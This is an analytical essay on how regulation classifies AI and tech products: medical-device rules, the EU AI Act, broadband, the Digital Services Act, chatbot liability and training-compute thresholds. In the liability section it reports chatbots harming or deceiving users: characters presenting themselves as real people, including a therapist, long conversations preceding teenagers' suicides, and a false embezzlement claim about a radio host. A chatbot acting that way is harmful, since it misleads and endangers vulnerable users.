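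American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes slightly further by not enforcing its device rules against low-risk "general wellness" products. Their makers may mention disease in limited ways, for example by claiming that exercise can help reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes. An app marketed as helping people sleep better is a wellness product, while one marketed as detecting sleep apnoea is a device. A separate exemption for software that supports a clinician's decisions does not cover tools for patients.

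In July 2025, the FDA warned Whoop, which makes a fitness wristband, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. Whoop said the feature was for wellness, but the agency replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently connected with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, and a non-invasive wearable can now estimate blood pressure as a wellness product if its maker does not present the readings as medical-grade or offer them for diagnosis or treatment. The maker's claims therefore matter more than they did in 2025, although the product must still be low-risk.

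The guidance suits wristbands better than chatbots, because a single chatbot conversation can move from bedtime routines to chest pain. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the same week. Users can connect their medical records and fitness apps, ask about test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI says the product is meant to support medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Its general usage policies also forbid tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved.

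People use chatbots for much more than wellness. OpenAI said at the launch that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. In a survey it published that month, about three in five American adults had recently used AI tools for their health. Of these, 55% had used them to check or explore symptoms and 44% to learn about treatment options. The survey covered AI tools in general, and looking up a symptom is not the same as getting a diagnosis. But someone who describes a rash and asks what it is wants something close to a diagnosis, regardless of the product's stated purpose.

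The FDA does not have to accept a seller's disclaimer that a product is not a medical device. Its regulations define intended use by the seller's objective intent, which the agency can infer from the product's design and the circumstances of its sale as well as from its label. A chatbot that names a likely disease from a patient's blood tests would be hard to defend as a wellness product. The same chatbot can also explain what haemoglobin is, a function that would be much easier to defend.

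The FDA seems likely to enforce the regulations less strictly than they allow. When the new guidance came out, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said that companies could offer software without FDA regulation if it simply provides information. This lowers the chance of reclassification in the earlier cost comparison, but it does not make the label any more accurate. OpenAI's wording fits the more lightly regulated category, but this does not prove that the company chose that wording to avoid device rules. A company worried about patients relying on a chatbot's mistakes would also tell them not to use it for diagnosis.

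### Should a general-purpose tool carry every use's duties?

Providers argue that a tool with no specific purpose should not be subject to the duties attached to every possible use of it. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the Commission's advisory forum on the Act, reports that large model providers have made this argument against the draft guidelines. They say the guidelines would classify almost every general-purpose model as high-risk, since such a model can do almost any task.

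The wording of the Act gives them some support because it refers to the use that the provider intends. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance told MLex that designing a system for a high-risk use differs from merely not preventing that use. DLA Piper (2026) similarly argues that the user of a multi-purpose assistant determines its specific use and so defines its intended purpose. The draft guidelines are open to challenge because they rely partly on whether a high-risk use is foreseeable, while the Act treats foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose. A court might decide that a provider that says nothing about hiring has not specified hiring as a use.

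Providers also have a practical argument. Testing a hiring tool properly requires knowing which jobs it will be used to fill, who will apply and who will check its recommendations, and the maker of a general assistant knows none of this. Regulators similarly don't treat a word processor as recruitment software just because managers use it to write rejection letters.

But an assistant that ranks 200 candidates does much more of the hiring work than a word processor, and its maker can influence how it responds. abeldantas points out that providers already train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so they cannot claim to be unable to restrict their models. This comparison is only partly convincing, because a request for a bomb recipe is usually easy to recognise, while a request to compare two CVs could come from a recruiter or from an applicant choosing between two drafts.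 A request to rank 200 named applicants is much less ambiguous, and a provider that says its assistant is not for hiring could reasonably have it decline.

EU lawmakers have already used such a standard elsewhere in the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the summer's amendments, bans systems intended to generate intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A provider of a general image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban by claiming it intended other uses, but it does not have to make misuse impossible. Lawmakers did not apply this test of reasonable safeguards to hiring and education, though they could have.

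Leaving the duties to users also creates problems. Under the Act, a business that turns a general assistant into a hiring tool can become the provider of a high-risk system. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry called this a "massive time bomb" in the MLex article, because one employee who breaks company policy by using the assistant to screen CVs might make the business a provider without management knowing. The business would then owe technical documentation for a system it did not build. If a student at home asks a general assistant to assess an essay, there is no professional deployer to take on any duties.

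The providers are right that capability alone should not make a system high-risk. The draft guidelines do not go that far, because a provider can avoid the high-risk classification by actually limiting what it offers. It could sell a hiring edition that meets the high-risk requirements and a general edition that does not rank candidates. CEE Legal Matters raises a similar possibility, in which OpenAI would allow CV screening only for a few valuable clients, and suggests that the two offerings could count as different systems. That would be fair if the general edition declined to rank candidates. If it produced the same list of ten names for any manager who asked, the editions would differ only in their contracts.

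## Bundling or splitting a service to change its category

A law that puts duties on "a service" or "a system" has to define where one ends and another begins. A phone company that sells calls together with voice mail could be selling one service or two. If the law regulates calls but not message storage, and the package counts as a single message-storing service, the company can escape the rules on calls by giving every customer a mailbox. A company can also split a regulated function into parts that each look too minor to regulate. Either way, customers get much the same product and the company can keep advertising what it does, whereas a company that disclaims a purpose can't advertise its product for that purpose.

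### American broadband, 2002 to 2025

A home broadband connection carries data to and from the internet and includes functions that process information, such as the domain name system (DNS), which finds the numerical address behind a web address. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 has a category for each. A telecommunications service transmits information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content. An information service offers the ability to store, process or retrieve information "via telecommunications". Companies that sell telecommunications services are common carriers, which must charge reasonable and non-discriminatory rates, let other carriers connect to their networks and pay into a fund for universal service. Companies that sell only information services do not automatically have these duties.

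Every information service needs a telecommunications link, so an internet provider's duties depend on whether it sells that link or merely uses it. In 2002 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that cable companies used the link rather than sold it. Brand X, a small internet provider, was among those that challenged the decision, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 by six votes to three.

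The justices disagreed about the word "offer". In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a car dealer offers cars, and it would be odd to say the dealer also offers engines. He concluded that the FCC could reasonably treat the cable link and functions such as DNS as one finished product, because customers always use them together. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of the time, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and Thomas did not hold that the FCC's reading of the Act was the best one. Justice Stephen Breyer, who voted with the majority, thought the FCC had stayed within its powers "just barely".

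Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable company to a pizzeria that bakes a pizza, brings it to your house and denies that it offers delivery. People with dial-up or DSL, which run over phone lines, needed a physical connection and internet functions, and companies had to sell the two separately. Scalia argued that those customers would naturally see cable as supplying both. Thomas replied that you can collect a pizza yourself, but you cannot buy internet access without a connection. Scalia's view seems closer to what people were paying for, since many subscribers used other companies' e-mail and websites and wanted the cable company mainly for its speed.

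The challengers also warned that phone companies could now escape regulation by bundling calls with a service such as voice mail. Thomas answered that adding voice mail would not exempt a phone company, because a call works almost the same way without it. A link loses its separate status only if it is integral to the information service. Regulators can apply this test to other bundles by asking whether the regulated function would still work without the addition. The test is less useful against a company that can redesign its product so that the two functions depend on each other.

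| When | Decision | Category of home broadband |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The FCC classifies cable broadband | Information service (cable only) |
| 2005 | The Supreme Court upholds the FCC, which then reclassifies DSL | Information service |
| 2015 | The FCC reclassifies broadband under President Obama | Telecommunications service |
| December 2017 | The FCC votes to reverse itself under President Trump | Information service |
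| 2024 | The FCC reverses itself again under President Biden, but a court suspends the order before it takes effect | Telecommunications service on paper |
| January 2025 | The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, strikes down the 2024 order | Information service |

Until 2005, phone companies, unlike cable companies, had to open their DSL lines to rival internet providers, so two neighbours could have similar connections under different rules. The FCC removed the difference by dropping the requirement for DSL. In 2015 and 2024 it put broadband in the more heavily regulated category to impose net neutrality, which stops providers from blocking or slowing particular websites.

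Connections became much faster over these two decades, but they still combined transmission with functions such as DNS. The duties changed because officials classified the same combination differently. They changed less in practice than they appear to in the table. One Sixth Circuit judge calculated that the lighter category had applied for all but three of the previous 28 years. Even when the FCC chose the heavier category, it waived many of the traditional duties, including rate regulation.

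Courts applying *Chevron* had upheld both the 2015 order and its reversal. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in 2024, so the Sixth Circuit had to determine the Act's best reading for itself in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). It held that broadband is an information service because providers offer customers the ability to acquire, store and use data. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concludes that the FCC will have no general direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts. EPIC's *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025) says that consumers also lost a likely protection against having their location data sold without consent.

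The broadband companies lobbied and sued for the lighter category, but they did not have to rebuild their service to get it. The episode therefore shows that many duties can depend on whether a package counts as one offer, but it is little evidence of how often firms bundle to escape those duties. It also matters for AI in the United States, because a federal agency that wants to fit chatbots into an old statutory category can no longer rely on a court to accept any reasonable reading of the statute.

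### Gmail and SkypeOut

The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in June 2019. At the time, EU telecoms law covered services that consisted "wholly or mainly" in conveying signals over electronic networks.

SkypeOut was a paid feature of the Skype software that let users call ordinary phone numbers. Belgium's regulator fined Skype for failing to register it. Skype argued that it supplied software and that other companies carried the calls. The court ruled that SkypeOut was a telecoms service, because Skype charged for it and had agreements with phone companies to complete the calls. Skype's terms of use disclaimed responsibility for transmission, but the court gave this no weight, because otherwise any provider could avoid the law by adding such a disclaimer.

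Eight days later the court ruled that Gmail was not a telecoms service. The court accepted that Google plays some part in conveying signals when it breaks e-mails into packets and puts them on the open internet. But internet providers do most of the conveying, and Google was not responsible for their work. Skype's arrangements with phone companies, which users never saw, therefore explain why the court classified the two services differently.

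EU lawmakers had already written a replacement, the European Electronic Communications Code, which was adopted in December 2018 and applied from December 2020. It covers "interpersonal communications services", which let a limited number of people exchange information directly and choose who receives it. It no longer matters who carries the signals. The definition includes Gmail and WhatsApp, but they have lighter duties than services that connect to phone numbers.

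The Code still leaves out communication that is only a minor feature of another service, which might include the chat channel in an online game. Under its recitals, this exception applies only if the feature cannot be used without the main service for objective technical reasons, and if the provider did not integrate it to get around the telecoms rules. A company that put a full messaging app inside a simple game to avoid those rules would fail at least the second condition, if a regulator could prove that purpose.

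### The layers of an AI product

An AI assistant has more layers than a phone service, and different EU laws apply to them.

| Layer | Example | Main EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network behind a chatbot | AI Act rules for general-purpose models |
| System | The model with a chat window, memory and tools | AI Act transparency rules, and high-risk rules for some purposes |
| Application | A recruitment or diagnostic product built on the system | AI Act high-risk rules and laws for particular sectors |
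| Search function | Answers drawn from live web pages | Digital Services Act rules for search engines |
| Hosted content | A custom chatbot that one user publishes for others | Digital Services Act rules for hosting services and platforms |

The company partly decides where these layers meet. For example, the maker of the hiring assistant from the previous section could split it into one component that extracts facts from CVs, another that compares them with the job description and a third that sorts the results. The maker could then claim that each component is exempt from the high-risk duties because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's draft guidelines reject this argument. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the guidelines treat a combined configuration as a single system for high-risk classification and assess "split architectures" as a whole.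 The firm notes that they still do not explain where one system ends, or whether the same approach applies outside this exemption.

Providers also have honest reasons to care about the boundary. A wide boundary can bring ordinary databases and spreadsheets into the technical documentation of a high-risk system. Meyers and colleagues, whose paper had support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, argue for "value-chain neutrality", the principle that the law should not favour one way of dividing up the technology without a clear justification. Under this principle, job candidates should get similar protection whether one company builds the whole hiring tool or three companies each supply a part. The Act does not fully achieve this after a product's release. If the underlying model is below the systemic-risk level, its maker has no duty to monitor it for incidents, report them, or share information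 about them with the firms that build on it.

### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

The Digital Services Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT came closer to meeting this definition when it gained access to the web. By October 2025 OpenAI was reporting 120.4 million monthly EU users for its search feature alone, well above the 45 million threshold. The figure for the six months to March 2026 was about 159 million.

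On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot in that category. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that because ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and public security. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

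The legal scholar Joan Barata had objected to this classification in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*. He argued that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and that the law should distinguish a tool that helps people search from one that gives an elaborated answer. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) disagreed, arguing that the Act allows results in any format and that people use the answers in place of a list of links.

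That argument is stronger on the format than on the words "intermediary service". Intermediaries normally transmit or store other people's information, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. According to the article, ChatGPT counts as a hosting service because it stores users' feedback. This reasoning is weak, since many websites store feedback without being intermediaries in any useful sense. When the article appeared in February 2026, no court had applied the definition to generative AI. OpenAI could raise this point if it challenged the designation.

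The General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled on another mixed service in September 2025. The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it an online platform. Zalando wanted to count about 30 million users, in proportion to the other sellers' share of sales. The court let the Commission count all 83 million because Zalando could not show which customers had seen only its own products. A company that mixes a regulated function with an unregulated one may have its whole audience counted unless it can show which users were exposed only to the unregulated one.

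ChatGPT has the opposite problem, because OpenAI counts its search users separately and it is unclear how far the duties extend beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the chat interface does not necessarily search the web. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its messaging. But they also argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway. Suppose a user asks how to register to vote and ChatGPT looks it up online. The user then asks which party has the better housing policy, and ChatGPT answers from its training. The search-engine duties may clearly apply only to the first answer, even though both answers are in the same conversation.

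A company could exploit this by moving search into a separate app or by making its chatbot answer more often from training alone. OpenAI has instead built search fully into ChatGPT, which makes commercial sense because answers without current information are worth less. Being classified as a search engine could even help OpenAI, because the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, requires Google to share certain search data with rival search engines.

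A chatbot can also come under the Digital Services Act through the platform that contains it. In October 2025, the Commission said that large AI models could be covered if a company integrated them into a designated service (Agence Europe, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*). It acted on this in January 2026 by opening an investigation into the social network X over its built-in chatbot, Grok. Grok did not need its own designation because X already had one. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that ChatGPT itself belongs partly in the platform category because it offers custom applications as well as search.

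### Models inside very large platforms

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the risk-management rules of the Digital Services Act apply to models and systems embedded in designated platforms and search engines. The corresponding AI Act obligations "should be presumed to be fulfilled", unless significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover emerge and are identified in the models.

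This may give the developer of a systemic-risk model a reason to bundle it with a designated service. OpenAI, for instance, could argue that its risk assessment for ChatGPT also satisfies part of what the AI Act requires for the model underlying it. Lawmakers sensibly wanted to avoid duplicate work, since two assessments of the same election risk would mostly overlap.

But this presumption appears only in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but cannot override its articles. The two laws also cover different risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers of the most capable ones to examine risks that include help with biological weapons and loss of human control. A company might fit weapons under "public security" in the Digital Services Act, but loss of control has no obvious place there. Business customers may also use the same model through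 a programming interface, which is outside the designated service. The AI Office would learn little about what a biotechnology firm could do with the model from an assessment of how ChatGPT treats voters.

The schedules differ too. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains that OpenAI must assess the service's risks every year and before launching functions likely to have a critical impact on them. A developer could give a model dangerous abilities well before putting it into any public service.

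### Product, service, speech or someone else's content

In the United States, much of the dispute over chatbot categories takes place in lawsuits by people who say a chatbot harmed them or a relative, and the category affects what they have to prove. In most states the maker of a defective product is liable for injuries even if it took reasonable care, while a claim over a service usually requires proof of negligence. If the chatbot's output is protected speech, the First Amendment limits what a court can punish. If the output is someone else's content, the case may end early under Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for material that others provide.

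Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to fictional characters on the company's app. The company argued that the app was a service that delivered ideas and expression, and that courts had long refused to apply product liability to such things. In 1991, a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a mushroom encyclopedia were not a product, after two people who relied on the book needed liver transplants. If every harmful sentence counted as a manufacturing fault, publishers would have to guarantee everything they printed.

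In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. One app can therefore be a product for some claims and not for others. Age checks are easy to separate from speech. Garcia also complained that characters presented themselves as real people, including a therapist, and this design choice is harder to separate because users encounter it only as words.

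The company also argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive speech, whoever or whatever produces it. Its lawyers could point to video games, which the Supreme Court recognised as protected expression in 2011. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' rights, but said it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she was "not prepared" to decide at that stage that they were. The company's position is stronger than this suggests, because its staff choose the training data and shape how the characters behave, and users read the output much as they would read fiction. But nobody at the company chose or saw the particular sentences the boy received. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

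Treating output as speech does not rule out liability, but it changes the questions a court asks. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. Two days before the Garcia ruling, a Georgia judge decided for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. In a product case, a court would weigh a similar warning as part of the design, and the warning would not necessarily defeat the claim.

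Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the case. OpenAI included it among its defences in November 2025, in a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The argument for this defence is that a model recombines other people's writing in response to a user's prompt. This is plausible when a search function quotes a web page but much weaker when the chatbot composes a new sentence, because the statute does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the content.

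A company that claims protection under both Section 230 and the First Amendment seems to be calling the output both someone else's content and its own speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court used this tension against TikTok, reasoning that its recommendations were its own expression and so fell outside Section 230. A New York appeals court disagreed in July 2025, in a case brought by survivors and relatives of victims of the 2022 mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. The plaintiffs had described social media recommendation systems as defective products, which shows that claimants choose convenient labels too. The court held, by three votes to two, that the companies won either way, because Section 230 applied if the posts were other people's content and the First Amendment applied if the recommendations were the companies' own expression. Chatbot makers can cite this decision, but it concerned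 systems that only selected posts people had written.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product whether customers download it or use it online. Its recitals exclude information itself, including the contents of media files and e-books. A European court may therefore still have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is a defect in the software or just bad information.

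## Staying below a numerical threshold

Lawyers can argue for years about whether a package is one service or two. A numerical threshold is easier to apply, because anyone who can measure the quantity knows the category. But firms also know exactly how much they must cut to avoid the rule, and those that would otherwise land just above the threshold have the most reason to do it. Suppose any product above 100 units is subject to duties that cost $10 million to meet. A firm that planned 103 units can avoid the whole cost by giving up three, while a firm that planned 500 will probably comply.

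A firm may also reduce the measured quantity without changing what the system does, often by moving some of the work to where it does not count toward the threshold.

### Credit lines of 364 days

Before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, large banks moved mortgages and other assets into separate companies called conduits. A conduit paid for the assets by selling short-term debt, known as asset-backed commercial paper, and had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. Investors bought the paper because the bank promised to provide cash if the conduit could not find buyers for new paper.

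Under the capital rules of the time, a bank generally had to hold $80 million of capital against $1 billion of loans on its own books. A promise to cover a conduit's credit losses required the same capital. A promise to lend it cash required none if it lasted less than a year, so banks wrote their credit lines for 364 days and renewed them. In 2004 American regulators introduced a capital requirement for these short lines at a tenth of the full rate, or $8 million in this example.

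Officially, the lines covered a shortage of cash, not bad assets. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without Risk Transfer*, found that in practice the lines covered both, because the conduits' commercial paper nearly always fell due before the assets behind it were formally in default. Conduits held about $1.3 trillion of assets when investors stopped buying their commercial paper in August 2007. The banks then bore most of the losses. Only about 2.5% of the commercial paper outstanding that July had defaulted by the end of 2008, so nearly all the outside investors got their money back.

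The economists also found that banks with less capital made more use of guarantees that reduced their capital requirements. Spain and Portugal required the same capital whether assets were in a conduit or on the bank's own books, and banks there sponsored almost no conduits. This suggests that lower capital requirements were a major reason banks elsewhere sponsored them.

### Chips designed for the export limit

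In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports to China of chips that met or exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the first limit and exactly met the second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test". It later made a similar version of its faster H100, called the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, after its engineers found ways to work around the slower connections.

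A year later the department dropped the data-exchange limit. It controlled processing power directly and added a threshold for processing power per unit of chip area, partly to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less processing power but very fast memory, so it was well suited to running trained models.

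Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line, she would control it "the very next day". The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, and that summer it agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the US government received 25%. The following month the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case for chips below new limits on processing power and memory bandwidth, and the H200 is below both. Access to the Chinese market now depends heavily on both governments' decisions, since China has discouraged its companies from buying some of these chips.

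The A800 and H800 are good evidence that Nvidia designed around a threshold, because it reduced the controlled quantity and left processing power unchanged. The evidence from the H20 is more mixed. Nvidia gave up much of what the government wanted to control, but the chip remained useful for a purpose that the new limits measured poorly.

### What the compute thresholds count

Frontier AI laws base thresholds on training compute because developers can estimate it before training starts and because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. For a typical language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

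One of the EU's two thresholds helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training took fewer than 10^23.

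The second threshold is 10^25 FLOP, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk and its provider takes on additional duties. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, but it cannot rely on its safety measures to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. By the estimate above, V3 is a general-purpose model but falls below the systemic-risk threshold.

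Only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters count toward the 10^23 threshold, but for the 10^25 threshold, developers must as a general rule include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the long first stage on large amounts of data), fine-tuning (which adapts the model afterwards), and generating private synthetic data (training examples produced by an AI model). If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

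Generating training data can account for most of the compute used to develop a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the training step would have missed over 99% of the compute.

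Developers can leave out compute for safety tests, failed experiments, separate models that score answers during training, and the training of any teacher model whose outputs they used. They can also leave out compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. On a literal reading, a developer could publish its generated examples and subtract the compute used to make them, although its competitors could then use them too. The Commission excludes this compute because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason hardly applies to a developer that made the data itself, so the Commission might reject the subtraction.

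Estimates can be off by up to 30%, so a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 in good faith could actually use 1.17 × 10^25. The threshold is still 10^25, and the developer must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, so outsiders may find an error hard to detect.

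California and New York both set their threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. New York adopted California's approach to which models are covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), the count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modifications that the developer makes.

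Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Under a 10^26 rule that counted only pre-training, the model would be 20% below the threshold. New York's rule counts both stages, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. Calling the reinforcement learning an update would not change this. The model would have crossed the EU's 10^25 threshold early in pre-training, and the EU treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so a new version number does not restart the count.

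The result is less certain if the company uses the 3 × 10^25 to generate private training data with another model. The EU would count that compute. New York's definition does not mention data generation, so the company could argue that its model had used only 8 × 10^25. The state could reply that generating the data was part of the computing "for" the training run.

### Getting more from the compute that counts

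*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold. It compares the AI Act with Executive Order 14110, under which President Biden required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the paper's American proposals now matter mainly as ideas for state laws. The paper documents no case of a developer using these techniques to escape the rules.

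| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Correction proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos | Position under current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning | None, but the compute may go uncounted | Count it above 15% of the original training compute | The EU, California and New York count it |
| Reusing an existing model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times | Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for students | Largely open |
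| Expanding a smaller model | 20–76% | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth for expanded models | The smaller model's compute counts, but no law adjusts for the saving |
| Using more compute for each answer | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer; more in maths and coding | Add the equivalent training compute to the total | Open |

Fine-tuning was a gap in the American order because a developer could train a model to just below 10^26, continue training it and argue that the extra compute did not count. Pistillo and Villalobos did not want regulators to chase every small adaptation, since fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original compute. They looked for the smallest increase that reliably improves a model. In the experiments they used, a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, varied by about 1% by chance, so they took a 2% fall as a real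 improvement. Loss in those experiments fell roughly with compute to the power of 0.15, and the required increase was therefore

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%.

Current laws go further than the proposal by counting fine-tuning without such a minimum. This seems sensible, because average loss can hide large changes in particular skills. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which additional training using about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's maths test score from 45% to 68%.

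By the same formula, if a developer cuts a planned training run from 1.1 × 10^25 operations to 9.9 × 10^24 to stay below the EU threshold, the model's loss will be only about 1.6% higher. Developers of the most capable models would have to make much deeper cuts, so staying below the threshold is more realistic for companies some way behind them.

Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model. The larger model then learns faster than one trained from scratch. Suppose a developer would normally need 1.6 × 10^25 operations but can save half by expanding a smaller model. The total, including the smaller model's training as the EU guidelines require, is 8 × 10^24, so the model falls below the 10^25 threshold without the developer hiding any compute.

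Using more compute for each answer shifts work from training to inference (running the finished model). A model can reason for longer, or write many solutions and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 1,000 times the usual compute on each request may perform like one trained with 10^26. Their correction would count it as a model trained with 10^26 operations, which would put it above the EU threshold.

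*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the revoked American order attached any duty to inference. A threshold that counted inference would be hard to apply, because users often choose how long a model reasons, and the same model could be above the threshold for one request and below it for the next. Pistillo and Villalobos also doubted that the technique would be a worthwhile way to avoid duties, since the developer saves on training once but bears the extra cost on every request. That objection is weaker now that many developers sell long reasoning and would bear the cost anyway.

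### Distillation and the final RAISE Act

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos group it with two similar methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained agent guides a new one. In one experiment, the new agent needed about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch. In reincarnation, developers reuse earlier agents to train a new one. The savings are 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier performance and 2 to 5 times for surpassing it.

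Their estimate of a tenfold saving in compute is probably too high for ordinary distillation. It is based partly on students about a tenth the size of their teachers, and these smaller models may be less capable. In the language-model results they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than other models with the same performance, a 2.5-fold saving.

A developer might train a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 operations and never sell it. The developer then uses the teacher to generate private training data, which takes 10^24 operations, and trains a student model on that data with another 6 × 10^24. The EU guidelines don't count the teacher's own training, so the student's total is 7 × 10^24, below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. To classify the student as a systemic-risk model anyway, the Commission would have to show that it is highly capable despite its lower compute.

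A good reason not to count the teacher's compute in full is that a tiny model that runs on a phone would then count as a systemic risk on compute alone if a frontier model had taught it. The proposal to cover every student of a large teacher has the same defect, but a lower threshold for students would exempt most tiny models.

New York tried a version of this lower threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, the governor signed that act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the earlier text with one that has no distillation clause.

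The final law therefore covers a student model only through the general definition. A developer would argue that a student is a new model, not a "material modification" of its teacher. That argument is strong if the student starts from scratch and learns only from the teacher's outputs, but weaker if the developer cuts down the teacher's network and trains what remains. No court has interpreted the definition yet.

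If training the hidden teacher in the example took more than 10^26 operations, New York's law would still apply to the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer by training such a model, even if it never releases the model, and a large frontier developer must also manage catastrophic risks from internal use. But the student would not be a frontier model, so the developer could release it without publishing the transparency report that the law requires for frontier models.

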